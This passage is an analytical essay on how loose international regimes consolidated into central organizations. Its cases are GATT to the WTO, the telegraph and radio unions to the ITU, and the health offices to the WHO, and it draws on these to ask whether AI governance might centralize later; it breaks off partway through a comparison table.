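# How loose international regimes became central organizations, and whether AI governance could follow

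## What it means for a loose arrangement to become a central organization

Many international organizations began as looser arrangements, such as a provisional treaty, a series of conferences, several offices with overlapping duties, or a club of ministers. The best-known example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened on 1 January 1995. Its core rules go back to October 1947, when 23 governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a package of tariff cuts and trade rules. They put it into effect provisionally in 1948 because they expected a full International Trade Organization to follow. That organization was never created. The United States gave up on ratifying its charter in 1950, and GATT stayed provisional for 47 years, according to the WTO's *The GATT years*.

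The text of GATT contained no provision for an organization. *WTO and GATT*, a short comparison by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, explains that officials still had to meet and needed secretarial support, so an ad hoc body grew up around the agreement and lasted almost half a century. The WTO has a firmer legal basis. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* gives it legal personality, meaning that it can sign agreements, own property and act in law in its own name. It has a director-general, whose staff may not take instructions from any government, and a budget to which every member must contribute. One set of agreements binds all the members, and the WTO runs a system for settling disputes under them.

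Consolidation is the name for this kind of change: a loose or divided regime comes under one central organization or one governing treaty.

### Regimes, organizations and kinds of law

An international regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow in one area, with or without an organization to run them. The regime that protects diplomats, for example, has no organization in charge of it. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) provides the standard definition, which excludes one-off bargains that last only as long as they suit both sides. For Krasner, principles and norms define a regime, so its rules and decision-making procedures can change without making it a different regime. By that standard, the creation of the WTO was mostly a change within the trade regime, since its members undertook in the preamble to its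 founding agreement to preserve the basic principles of the old system. Consolidation can therefore leave a regime's aims intact while changing who looks after the rules and what happens to a government that breaks them.

Krasner reports the political economist Susan Strange's objection that regimes have little or no effect of their own, because any shift in bargaining power or national interest easily upsets them. If Strange is right, a new charter and secretariat mostly reflect a change in power that has already happened.

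A formal international organization, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), is a body founded by a treaty, with member states, a secretariat and legal personality. An informal body, such as the G20 group of large economies, is a standing group of states or agencies that meets and sets rules without a founding treaty. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) presents a data set of informal bodies based on a narrower definition. It requires high-level members and recurrent meetings, and it rules out a secretariat as well as a treaty. The paper treats formal and informal bodies as ends of a spectrum. The Eurogroup of finance ministers falls between the two because it has had a treaty basis since 2009 but still has no secretariat.

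Sometimes several institutions govern the same area and none ranks above the others. Raustiala and Victor named this pattern a "regime complex" in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*. In their example, at least five sets of international agreements, including the WTO's rules on intellectual property and the UN's biodiversity convention, deal with who owns seeds and plant genes. States had no agreed way to decide which rule applied when two conflicted, and each government could take its case to whichever forum suited it best.

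Hard law is binding, precise and interpreted by a third party such as a court or panel. Soft law lacks one or more of those qualities. The WTO's agreements are hard law. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 countries that limits missile exports, uses soft law. Its members follow a common policy for a precise list of items, but none of it is legally binding. Governments can usually agree on soft law faster, give up less sovereignty, and revise it as they learn more, so a regime that stays soft has not necessarily failed.

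### Four tests

Centralization is a matter of degree, and even the trade regime is not fully centralized. Four tests make it possible to compare a regime before and after a change, and with other regimes.

| Test | Question | GATT, 1948–94 | WTO, from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Is there a founding treaty, and does the body have legal personality? | Provisional treaty, no organization in law | Permanent treaty, legal personality |
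| Standing machinery | Does it have its own secretariat and budget? | Ad hoc secretariat | Both, with a basis in the treaty |
| Authority | Can it decide, inspect or rule without each state's fresh consent? | Hardly: a losing government could block a ruling | Yes for disputes, mostly no for new rules |
| Common coverage | Is there one membership and one set of rules? | Core rules for all, side agreements for some | One package for all, with a few exceptions |

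The fourth test is easy to overlook. In the 1970s GATT's members negotiated side agreements on subjects such as subsidies and customs valuation, but in most cases only a fairly small number of mainly industrialized countries signed. As a result, two members could have quite different obligations.

Governments can give up authority to an international organization in two ways. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling*, distinguish pooling, where states accept some form of majority voting, from delegation, where they hand tasks to an independent body. They see no reason to expect the two to go together. An organization with a strong secretariat, for example, may still let each member state veto decisions.

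A government that joins the WTO agrees in advance to rulings under the existing rules but keeps most of its say over new ones. Members have delegated disputes to panels, but they still make most decisions by consensus, which the founding agreement defines as no member present formally objecting. If consensus fails, the agreement allows votes, and a three-fourths majority can adopt an interpretation of the rules that applies to every member. An amendment that alters members' rights takes effect only after two thirds of the members accept it, and then only for those that have accepted it.

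### How the tests come apart

A body can advance on one test while staying the same or falling back on another. Vabulas and Snidal found 36 informal bodies that had become more formal over time. Of these, 21 added a permanent secretariat but no treaty, 4 adopted a treaty but no secretariat, and only 11 did both.

Scores that add up institutional features can hide differences in power. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a study of an organization that China proposed in 2025, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) rated fifteen AI governance instruments and bodies from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which are not binding, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is a treaty, both scored 4.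 The scale measures the organizational structure behind an instrument, not its power.

A loose arrangement can gain a treaty and still lose authority. Each state must ratify a new treaty before joining it, and a reluctant state can demand weaker powers in return. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes this as a trade-off between breadth and depth, and uses the climate regime as an example. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement expected opposition in the US Senate, so they settled for national pledges and reviews with few legal obligations. This let the United States join on the president's approval alone, but it meant weaker obligations for every party.

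In 1961 the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), which had coordinated American aid to Europe under the Marshall Plan, became the OECD. It had a new convention and gained the United States and Canada as full members, so it looked stronger if judged only by its legal basis and membership. But it did not take over the code by which the OEEC had freed trade among its members.

### Five routes

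Governments have consolidated regimes in at least five ways.

- Merging bodies. Europe had one organization for space research and another for launchers until 1975, when their members merged them into the European Space Agency.
- Codifying several treaties in one. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 folded a stack of earlier drug treaties into one text.
- Converting a body to a new purpose. The OEEC had outlived the Marshall Plan when its members turned it into the OECD.
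- Replacing a body with a successor, as the WTO replaced GATT. Negotiating a new organization is expensive, so one would expect governments to repair the old one. Yet Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier, in *To reform or to replace?*, count some 60 intergovernmental organizations that a legal successor directly replaced over the past century.
- Adding powers to an existing body. The European Union grew largely in this way out of a community for coal and steel. Growth is not automatic, though. Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering cooperation*, observe that some organizations gather delegated authority over time while in others it stays static or declines. Their hypothesis is that an open-ended founding contract leaves members room to discover new uses for the organization.

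Real cases often fit more than one route. The textbook *An Introduction to International Institutional Law* lists the changes from OEEC to OECD and from GATT to WTO as examples of succession. But the OECD's convention carried over the OEEC's legal personality, so legally the OECD is the same organization under a new name. The textbook's most famous example, the United Nations, succeeded the League of Nations for practical purposes but not for all legal ones. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) studies what became of the roughly 200 international organizations that states have terminated over two centuries, and starts from the assumption that many of these terminations involved no neat transfer of mandate and assets.

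When governments replace an existing body with a new one, they must settle who takes over its functions, staff, assets and debts, and they can choose not to pass on some of its powers. Adding powers to the existing body avoids most of those questions, but it works only if the founding treaty allows it or the members agree to amend the treaty.

### Why the question comes up for AI

Some people argue that governments can begin with a network of AI institutions and centralize later if the stakes rise. Cihon and colleagues came close to this view in 2020. They expected AI governance to stay fragmented for now, warned that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and advised close monitoring of existing institutions before any decision to centralize. The peer-reviewed version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, repeats the warning and the advice. Such a plan assumes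 that governments will be able to centralize when they want to. As evidence that coordination from below can slowly produce a central body, Cihon and colleagues say that GATT and numerous regional, bilateral and sectoral trade treaties all coalesced into the WTO. This overstates the consolidation, since regional and bilateral trade agreements continued alongside the WTO. The process was also slow, and AI policy may not have as much time. Cihon and colleagues concede that it took decades, with many years of forum shopping and inaction, and that the final round of negotiations alone lasted 91 months.

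### What nine successes cannot show

The nine transitions that follow range from the telegraph and radio unions to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. They were chosen because all nine ended in some degree of consolidation, so they can't show how often loose arrangements consolidate.

The closest thing to a base rate comes from Vabulas and Snidal, who tracked 149 informal bodies founded since 1815. By 2017, 94 were still purely informal, 19 had ended without a replacement, and 36 had taken on some formal structure. Only eleven of those 36, or about one in fourteen of all the bodies, had acquired both a treaty and a secretariat. This took them more than 20 years on average, and the inter-American system that became the Organization of American States took 122.

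These figures are rough, because informal groups leave few traces, and Vabulas and Snidal say their data may lean towards the better established ones. They also count the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe among the eleven, although its members have never adopted a founding treaty, so the true number may be lower. But the 94 bodies that remain informal are on average only 19 years old, and some may formalize yet. The count also doesn't cover regimes that started from a provisional treaty, a set of overlapping offices or several separate conventions, as several of the nine did. Still, it gives little support to the idea that loose bodies normally become formal as they age. Most stayed informal, and Vabulas and Snidal think governments often value informality for its own sake.

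The nine cases are better suited to testing whether shocks are necessary for consolidation than whether shocks cause it. A shock here means a sudden event, such as a war or a financial crash, that changes what governments will agree to. If even one regime consolidated without a shock, then shocks are not necessary. But nine consolidations that each followed a shock would not prove that shocks cause consolidation, because plenty of loose regimes have come through wars and crashes and stayed loose. Testing the causal claim requires cases where a shock occurred but no central organization formed.

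## Telegraph and radio: the making of the International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies and sets technical standards for communications networks. Governments created it in Madrid in 1932 by combining two treaty systems, one for the telegraph and one for radio. The first telegraph convention dates from 1865 and the first radio convention from 1906. For most of the period between 1906 and 1932, the two systems had different members and held separate conferences, but they shared an office in Bern.

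### The telegraph union

The telegraph regime was itself a product of consolidation. Early telegraph lines stopped at national borders, where clerks handed messages across. *L'Union internationale des télécommunications et son Bureau* (Meyer, 1946), a history by an official of the Bern office, reports that in 1848 Prussia had to conclude fifteen agreements with other German states just to connect Berlin with the edges of its own kingdom. Austria and several German states formed a regional telegraph union in 1850, and France and four other states followed with a second in 1855. By the end of the 1850s, the two unions had nearly uniform rules.

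In 1865 France invited the European powers to Paris to negotiate a general treaty, and twenty states signed it. France left out Britain because private companies ran the British telegraphs. Britain joined in 1871, after creating a state monopoly.

At first, the government that had hosted the most recent conference handled the paperwork. At the Vienna conference of 1868, the Swiss delegate complained that national administrations were applying the rules inconsistently. The conference set up a permanent bureau, which opened in Bern under Swiss supervision.

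At St Petersburg in 1875, the members cut the convention down to lasting principles and moved everything likely to change into annexed regulations. Telegraph officials could then revise the regulations without a diplomatic conference, and in 1885 they added the first telephone rules. The convention itself stayed the same for 57 years.

### Marconi and the radio convention

Radio got its own treaty because of a commercial dispute. Guglielmo Marconi's company, the early leader in ship radio, told its operators to exchange messages only with other Marconi stations. In 1902 Prince Heinrich of Prussia tried to send a courtesy message to President Theodore Roosevelt while crossing the Atlantic, and the coast station refused it because his ship carried another maker's equipment. ITU's *From Semaphore to Satellite* (1965), a centenary history, links this incident to the preliminary conference held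 in Berlin in 1903. Seven of the nine countries present agreed that coast stations should accept messages from any ship. Britain and Italy, which had contracts with Marconi, did not.

The full conference met in Berlin in 1906, and 27 states signed the first radiotelegraph convention. Article 3 obliged coast stations and ships to exchange messages whatever equipment they used. Britain could not accept this in full without breaking its contracts, so the negotiators let each government exempt some coast stations if it opened others nearby to everyone.

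The United States also wanted the duty to apply between ships. Tower (1906), the American ambassador, reported in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* that the chief British delegate said his side would fight this "tooth and nail". The Americans won the vote, and Britain came close to walking out. The conference kept Britain in by moving the ship-to-ship rule into a separate agreement. The text in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) shows 21 signatures on that agreement, with Britain and Italy among the six states missing. Italy also delayed ratifying the convention itself until its Marconi contracts ended or it could negotiate an earlier date.

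The radio convention applied ten articles of the 1875 telegraph convention to radio, and the conference asked the Bern bureau to act as its central office. Meyer recounts that the French delegation had proposed this because it expected the two unions to merge eventually. They merged 26 years later. Until then there was formally only one union, since the name "Radiotelegraph Union" never became official. The radio side consisted of a treaty, a series of conferences and a share of the telegraph union's secretariat.

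### What the Titanic changed

The Titanic sank in April 1912, and the next radio conference met in London that summer. During the conference, the Marconi company announced that it had told its operators to communicate with all ships. The delegates then voted unanimously to require ships to exchange messages with each other as well as with shore stations. They also ordered coast stations to stop transmitting and listen for distress calls for three minutes every 15 minutes. Ships with limited radio hours had to listen for the first ten minutes of each hour when their stations were otherwise closed.

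The disaster probably sped up the end of the dispute, but it was not the only cause. Meyer writes that states had gradually been overcoming their difficulties since 1906, and that several disasters at sea had moved public opinion. The shock led to stricter rules, but governments still refused to make radio compulsory on all ships because they thought this would intrude on each country's internal jurisdiction. They also did not create a new organization or combine the two treaties.

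### A merger that failed in 1920

The First World War led to a much more ambitious plan. In May 1919, the leaders of the victorious powers met in President Wilson's Paris house and considered merging the telegraph and radio unions. Delegates from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan met in Washington in 1920 and drafted a treaty for a universal union of electrical communications, with a permanent council, a central bureau and a technical commission for radio. Each of the five powers would have had six votes.

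They agreed on most of this fairly quickly, but then the American delegation entered a reservation. The United States belonged to the radio convention but not the telegraph convention, because private companies owned most of its telegraphs and cables. It could probably join the new union only through a separate protocol, if at all, and the companies had not yet studied the draft. The world conference that was supposed to adopt the treaty never met. Meyer blames the position of the American companies and a long quarrel over dividing Germany's captured undersea cables.

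A world war and the backing of the most powerful governments were not enough to bring about a merger. The merger that succeeded twelve years later came through the regular cycle of conferences, and the accounts of it do not mention any sudden event that triggered it.

### Why the two treaties no longer fitted

Radio and telegraph had never been fully separate services. A message from a ship travelled by radio to the coast and then by wire to its destination, and the sender paid for both parts. But governments could treat radio as a special case as long as it mainly served ships. By the late 1920s, it also carried messages between continents, as telegraph cables did, and it carried speech as well as Morse code.

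The telegraph and radio rules increasingly overlapped. In 1925 the telegraph conference extended its rules for wire messages to radio messages. Between 1924 and 1927 governments also set up separate technical committees for telephones, telegraphs and radio. The two conventions referred to each other, according to ITU's account of its treaties. But governments had put up with two treaties for nearly thirty years, so the overlap alone does not explain the merger. To merge the treaties, they also needed terms that the United States could accept and a draft to work from.

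At the Washington radio conference of 1927, governments that ran their own communications wanted detailed international rules, while those that left communications to private companies wanted the rules to leave business matters alone. The conference therefore split the rules into three documents. A convention held the general principles, and general regulations covered matters that governments normally control, such as the use of frequencies. Additional regulations dealt with operation and management, including charges. The United States and Canada signed only the convention and the general regulations.

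The telegraph conference of 1925 and the radio conference of 1927 both asked governments to consider a merger, but neither appointed anyone to prepare it. In 1930 Mr Boulanger, vice-director of the bureau in Bern, published a draft of a combined convention in the bureau's journal on his own responsibility. Many governments sent comments, and he published a revised version in 1932.

### Madrid, 1932

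The telegraph and radio conferences both opened in Madrid on 3 September 1932. They were legally separate because each had its own treaty to revise and its own members, but they elected the same chairman. They handled common questions in ten joint plenary meetings and two joint committees, one on the convention and the other on voting rights. The convention committee started from Boulanger's second draft, according to *50th anniversary of the Madrid Conferences* (1982), an article in the ITU's journal.

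The radio conference then drew up the technical rules for radio, called the radio regulations, and the telegraph conference produced one set for telegraphs and another for telephones. Nobody tried to write a single rulebook. Meyer thinks one would have been impossible in practice, and says the failure of 1920 had taught the delegates not to try.

Delegates signed the new convention on 9 December. It replaced four telegraph conventions and three radio conventions, and took effect on 1 January 1934. Some delegates wanted to keep the word "telegraph" in the name, and others wanted to list all three services. They compromised on "telecommunication" because it was fairly short and favoured none of the services.

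The Madrid convention made few substantive changes, and most of its articles were quite general, but it widened the scope of arbitration. Under the 1906 radio convention, a dispute went to arbitration only if both sides agreed. Governments made arbitration compulsory for radio disputes in 1927 and extended this to telegraphs and telephones at Madrid, so either side could demand arbitration in any dispute over the new convention or its regulations. The parties still chose the arbitrators themselves, as there was no standing court.

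The radio rules also became firmer. In 1927 governments had treated the table of frequencies as a guide, but now they agreed to assign frequencies in line with it. They also had to notify Bern, normally six months before a new station went on the air. The Soviet Union took part this time. The organizers had not invited it in 1927, so it had no obligation to follow the table, which was one reason 32 European broadcasting stations were operating outside the agreed bands.

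The delegates did not settle how many votes each country should have. Colonial powers had long claimed extra votes for their possessions, and the 1927 convention had dropped the subject because nobody could agree. The Madrid conferences adopted a voting rule for their own use only, which let governments merge the telegraph and radio regimes without first resolving the dispute.

### How the United States could join

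The American delegation arrived with instructions to press for the plan used in 1927. The United States could accept a combined convention only if it did not interfere with matters left to private companies, as the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Sykes)* records.

Under Article 2 of the convention, as translated in the General Post Office's *International Telecommunication Convention* (1933), every member had to accept the convention and at least one of three sets of regulations: telegraph, telephone or general radio. A member that accepted the general radio regulations could choose to accept the additional radio regulations as well. The convention bound a government only for the services covered by the regulations it had accepted, and each set of regulations applied only between governments that had accepted it.

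The United States signed the convention, the general radio regulations and a protocol attached to them, but none of the other regulations. ITU's centenary history slightly overstates the importance of American membership when it calls it a great achievement that made the union truly international. The United States had belonged to the radio regime from the start, and at Madrid it accepted no telegraph or telephone obligations. But making the regulations optional did overcome the objection that had helped defeat the 1920 plan, and it let countries with state monopolies keep making detailed rules for one another.

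### Why the merger was cheap

By 1932 the Bern bureau had served both regimes for about a quarter of a century. It collected information on telegraph services and radio stations, and prepared documents for both regimes' conferences. Governments renamed the bureau and kept it under Swiss supervision, so they did not have to choose a new headquarters, combine two staffs or decide which head of office would lose a job.

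The union's bureau recorded its spending on radio separately from its spending on telegraphs and telephones. Governments paid only for the services whose regulations they had accepted, so a country that had accepted only the radio regulations did not have to pay for the telegraph.

### Atlantic City, 1947

The union still had no body that could act for its members between conferences, and the Second World War led to a nine-year gap. Italy postponed the conferences planned for Rome in 1942, and the members, who had last met in Cairo in 1938, did not meet again until 1947. By then, demand for frequencies had grown. ITU's centenary history says that experts in the 1930s had little trouble dividing the spectrum among those who wanted it, but that the task was much harder by 1947.

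The United States, which in 1932 had wanted to abolish the radio committee, now led the effort to reorganize the union. According to an ITU chronology, the members created an Administrative Council and an International Frequency Registration Board at Atlantic City, New Jersey, and the union became a specialized agency of the United Nations. A specialized agency has its own members, budget and governing bodies, and works with the UN under an agreement.

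The council had 18 member states and met between the large conferences. The failed plan of 1920 had also included a permanent council. The frequency board had eleven members, who were supposed to act independently of their governments. They checked new frequency assignments against the rules and recorded them. Proper registration gave a station a stronger claim to protection from interference, but the board could not order a station off the air. The union also replaced the Swiss-run bureau with its own secretariat, which it moved to Geneva in 1948.

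### The four tests

| Test | Before 1932 | After 1934 | After 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Separate telegraph and radio treaties | One treaty for all services | Revised treaty and UN agency status |
| Standing machinery | Shared bureau under Swiss supervision | Same bureau, with two accounts | Own secretariat, permanent council and frequency board |
| Authority | Limited, with compulsory arbitration for radio disputes from 1927 | Compulsory arbitration for all disputes, firmer frequency rules | Independent board examines and records frequencies |
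| Common coverage | Two overlapping memberships | One convention, optional regulations | One convention, but some members still opt out of some regulations |

The 1932 merger contributed most to the union's legal basis, and the 1947 reform to its administrative structure. Participation remained uneven throughout. By Meyer's count, 102 administrations were paying for the radio service in 1944, ten years after the merger took effect, and only 88 for telegraphs and telephones. The United States and Canada paid only for radio. Members could still refuse new regulations decades later, as many did in 2012 in a dispute over the internet.

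## Health: from several offices to the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the UN's public health agency. Its constitution took effect on 7 April 1948, and the WHO took over the work of the League of Nations' health arm, a wartime relief agency and a health office in Paris. The Pan American Sanitary Bureau in Washington, which was older than all three, became the WHO's regional office for the Americas but stayed a separate organization.

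Governments had already tried to combine the Paris office with the League's health work after the First World War. As with the telegraph and radio plan of 1920, the United States belonged to only one side of the proposed merger, and the plan failed.

### The offices before 1946

International cooperation on health began as a response to cholera. France called the first international sanitary conference in 1851, and Borowy (2011), in *International health work*, counts twelve by 1912. Governments wanted to keep epidemics out without giving up the gains from trade and migration. The seventh conference, in 1892, was the first to produce a convention that enough of them would ratify. Richards, in *The Port Health Service*, explains that ratification of later conventions usually took years, that governments sometimes withdrew their agreement, and that sanitary codes still differed widely when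 the Second World War began.

The conferences led to two permanent offices. In 1902 the American republics set up a bureau in Washington that later became the Pan American Sanitary Bureau. In 1907 a group of mostly European states, joined by the United States, agreed in Rome to create the Office International d'Hygiène Publique in Paris. According to Borowy, the Paris office was supposed to distribute information about disease, while the Washington bureau could also act against it.

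The League of Nations added a third body, its Health Organization, in the early 1920s. It had a committee of experts and a small staff, and its work went well beyond quarantine. It trained malaria specialists, studied housing and set international standards for medicines whose strength varied between laboratories. By 1935 it had standards for eleven therapeutic sera and four vitamins, among other substances, and 31 countries had officially adopted its units by 1937.

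The Paris office could no longer function properly after Germany occupied the city in 1940, and the war also curtailed the League's health work, according to *World War II*, part of an online exhibition on the wartime sanitary treaties. The Allies gave some of this work to the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), which they had founded in 1943 to help countries recover from the war. In 1944 an UNRRA commission drafted emergency sanitary conventions. The commission relied partly on work the Paris office had done just before the war, according to *The Creation of an Interim Health Organization*, from the same exhibition.

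### Why the merger of the 1920s failed

The League's covenant placed existing international bureaus under the League if the parties to their treaties consented. British officials wanted to apply this to the Paris office at once. One of them, Philip Noel-Baker, complained in May 1919 that the office seemed to do nothing but publish bulletins, according to League archives cited in *How Ineffective is the Existing International Health Office* (Khodnev, 2024).

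Typhus was spreading in Poland, and the League planned a £3.25 million relief campaign. By September 1921, an appeal to 28 governments had raised only £126,398.

An international conference in London drafted a merger plan in April 1920, with American delegates present. Collins (1921) said in *An Address to the Kensington Branch of the League of Nations Union* that the new body would report outbreaks faster and speed up the revision of sanitary conventions. The plan made room for the United States. According to *World Health* (1920), an article in a British hospital journal, countries outside the League could send delegates to the general committee if they belonged to the Paris office.

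The League's assembly approved a permanent health organization in December 1920, and the French government began seeking the consent of the Paris office's members. The French ambassador, Jusserand, forwarded the request to Washington in April 1921, but added that hints he had already received left little hope (*The French Ambassador (Jusserand) to the Secretary of State*). Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes refused three weeks later. His refusal blocked the change because the Paris office's members had to agree unanimously to amend its founding treaty.

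Khodnev attributes the US position more to shipping than to the Senate's rejection of the League. The rejection gave the government a reason not to want the League to control an office that the United States helped to run, but Khodnev finds this explanation insufficient because Americans took part in much of the League's health work anyway. He argues that the government expected a broader health body to bring more red tape for American vessels. But part of his case is that the Paris office issued licences to shipping companies, which is hard to reconcile with Borowy's description of an office that only distributed information.

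Hughes's letters fit the obvious explanation better. In a 1923 letter to President Coolidge (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to President Coolidge*), he said the government would naturally oppose any scheme that put the Paris office under League control. He mentioned shipping, but he thought League decisions could affect American vessels whether or not the two bodies worked together.

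Borowy says that France, like the United States, was unwilling to put the office under the League, and Khodnev thinks it wanted to keep a prestigious institution in Paris. But according to Jusserand's note, France was inclined to accept the plan with a few small changes, so its opposition was probably less firm than that of the United States. The office's director was also hostile and, according to Ludwik Rajchman, the League's medical director, refused to let two professors do research for the League at the Pasteur Institute.

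In 1923 the Paris office and the League of Nations settled for cooperation. The US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, already advised the League's health committee and was due to represent it on the joint committee that drafted the terms. The State Department told him not to represent the League's committee, so he represented the Paris office instead. The office kept its constitution, headquarters and independence, and its governing committee became an advisory council to the League's Health Organization. The office's president and nine members it chose took ten of the sixteen seats on the League's health committee.

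This arrangement lasted until the Second World War, but it was awkward to run. Khodnev describes tangled finances in which some governments paid for the Paris office, the League paid for some of the office's research, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave money to both. In a background paper from March 1946, the United Nations regretted that the original plan had failed "for political reasons".

### From San Francisco to New York

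By 1945 the main obstacle was gone, because the United States was a founding member of the United Nations. A health agency under the UN would not force the country to choose between an organization it belonged to and one it had rejected.

The San Francisco conference that founded the UN did not at first plan a health agency, according to *Between art and information*, a history of the WHO's public information work. Brazil and China proposed a general conference to create one, and the responsible committee unanimously approved their declaration. In the declaration, which appears in WHO's *Summary Report on Proceedings, Minutes and Final Acts* (1948), they asked the planners to consider how the new body should relate to the existing ones.

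Sixteen public health experts met in Paris in March and April 1946 to draft a constitution. They served in a personal capacity and worked from American, British, French and Yugoslav proposals. According to the US Social Security Administration, the American proposal was the basis for most of the draft apart from the preamble.

All UN members then sent delegations to a conference in New York, which ran from 19 June to 22 July. The delegates accepted the experts' plan for an annual assembly, an executive board and a secretariat without argument. Ukraine proposed permanent seats on the board for China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, but only one other delegation supported it. The delegates agreed that membership should be open to every state.

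Representatives of 61 states signed the constitution, but only two signed without reservation, so nearly all the rest still needed approval at home. The experts had suggested that the constitution take effect after 15 acceptances. The conference instead required 26, all from UN members, which is partly why another 21 months passed before the WHO existed.

### Winding up the Paris office

The founders still had to deal with the treaty of 1907, which renewed automatically every seven years. A member that wanted to leave had to give notice a year before the period ended. The current period ran until November 1949, and waiting for it to end would have left two organizations doing the same work.

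Sixty states signed a separate protocol in New York to avoid this. They agreed that, among themselves, the WHO or its temporary predecessor would perform the office's duties. The treaty would end once all its parties consented. If some had not consented by 15 November 1949, the states in the protocol would denounce it.

The protocol removed the veto that had stopped the merger in 1921. A government could still refuse to close the office, but it could no longer stop the others from leaving or moving the work elsewhere. The handover was gradual. The United Nations yearbook for 1947–48 records that the WHO and the Paris office were jointly running study groups on cholera, smallpox, plague, typhus and trachoma.

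The League's health functions were easier to move, because the League was closing and its assembly had already approved their transfer to the UN. The New York conference asked the UN to pass them on, and took over UNRRA's duties under the emergency sanitary conventions.

### The Interim Commission and cholera in Egypt

The delegates set up an Interim Commission of eighteen states to work until the constitution took effect. It was to prepare for the first assembly, and could also advise on any urgent health problem that a government brought to it. The delegates first drafted the text creating the commission as a resolution, but worried that this would be too weak a legal basis, so they made it a formal agreement for governments to sign. The UN advanced up to $300,000 for 1946 and expected to provide up to $1 million for 1947.

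In September 1947 cholera broke out in Egypt and killed about 20,000 people. The commission helped Egypt obtain vaccine from abroad and kept other governments informed. The epidemic may have encouraged some governments to complete their ratifications, but it cannot explain why they chose to create the WHO, because they had signed its constitution fourteen months before the outbreak.

### Rules that bind by default

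The WHO's constitution changed how governments make health rules. Under Article 21, the World Health Assembly can adopt regulations on five subjects:

- quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease
- the names of diseases, causes of death and public health practices
- standards for diagnostic procedures
- the safety, purity and potency of medicines and similar products in international trade
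- the advertising and labelling of those products

The World Health Assembly can adopt a regulation by a simple majority. Under Article 22, the regulation then binds every member except those that notify the director-general of a rejection or reservation before a deadline. The WHO's report on the conference calls this "contracting out", as opposed to "contracting in". Any other treaty the assembly adopts needs a two-thirds vote and binds only the members that accept it.

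The drafters borrowed the idea from other fields. They cited a 1933 sanitary convention for air travel, which allowed tacit approval of amendments, and the 1944 convention on civil aviation, whose technical standards took effect unless a majority of states objected.

Ukraine objected that contracting out would be "an infringement on sovereignty", and Belgium feared that a state might be bound by mistake because its officials had missed the notice. Britain, the United States, China, Mexico and Ireland replied that the WHO would write directly to national health administrations, the officials most concerned. The Soviet Union then proposed that regulations should bind all members once two thirds had formally approved them. It withdrew the amendment when someone pointed out that this could bind up to a third of the members without their consent, and so would infringe sovereignty much more than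 the rule it was meant to replace.

The conference also limited what the regulations could cover. The Soviet Union and several Latin American states defeated a proposal to let the assembly require members to block imports of substandard medicines, because they considered this a matter of trade policy.

In May 1951 the assembly adopted the International Sanitary Regulations, which covered six diseases, including cholera, plague and yellow fever. They took effect in October 1952 and replaced the older sanitary conventions among the states they bound. Governments no longer needed a diplomatic conference and a separate round of ratification to update the rules, though each could still opt out. The modern version, the International Health Regulations, keeps the opt-out, which the United States used in July 2025 to reject amendments the assembly had adopted the year before.

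This is a real but modest transfer of authority. A majority can adopt a new rule that binds every government except those that object in time. The delegates in New York also understood that the WHO would not operate inside a country without its government's approval.

### The Pan American exception

The WHO's report describes regional organization as "by far the most controversial question" at the conference. India, South Africa, the Soviet republics and several others wanted existing regional bodies to become subordinate committees of the WHO as quickly as possible. Most Latin American states wanted the Pan American Sanitary Bureau to keep a separate identity. The United States supported a "dual allegiance", under which the bureau would run its own programmes in line with WHO policies and also serve as the WHO's regional committee when needed. Egypt asked for the same treatment for the Arab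 League's new health bureau.

A committee of sixteen states worked out a compromise, which became Article 54. Under it, the Pan American organization will be integrated with the WHO "in due course", through common action and by the mutual consent of the competent authorities. The article sets no deadline for integration, and the Pan American side can withhold its consent.

Under a 1949 agreement, the Pan American bureau became the WHO's regional office for the Americas and its conference became the regional committee. Both kept their names, and the Pan American organization kept its own constitution and budget. It is now called the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) and still has this double role.

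The American republics had a working organization and 21 of the conference's 51 votes. The Paris office had no comparable group of defenders by 1946. The war had crippled it, and France itself had helped to draft the plan for a successor.

### The American exit

The constitution has no withdrawal clause. The New York conference recorded only that a member need not stay if an amendment changed its rights and obligations in a way it could not accept. When Congress approved American membership in June 1948, it reserved a broader right to leave on one year's notice, provided the United States met its financial obligations for the organization's current fiscal year. The first World Health Assembly accepted this reservation the following month.

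No other member had the same right. When the Soviet Union and its allies announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, the WHO treated them as inactive members, and they later returned.

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Lin (2026) describes the damage in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that draws on Reuters and the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo. The WHO cut its basic budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and reduced the number of departments at its headquarters from 76 to 34. It had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and has since lost 2,371 through layoffs and voluntary departures. China promised an extra $500 million over five years in May 2025, but Lin reports no record of a payment 17 months later.

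PAHO has its own legal basis, so leaving the WHO did not by itself take the United States out of PAHO. Vera (2026), in *PAHO revokes US measles elimination status, report says*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that PAHO revoked the country's measles-elimination status in November 2026 because the disease had been spreading there for more than a year. The separate identity that the American republics insisted on in 1946 has therefore preserved one channel of international health oversight of the United States after it left the WHO.

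### The four tests

| Test | Between the wars | After consolidation | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
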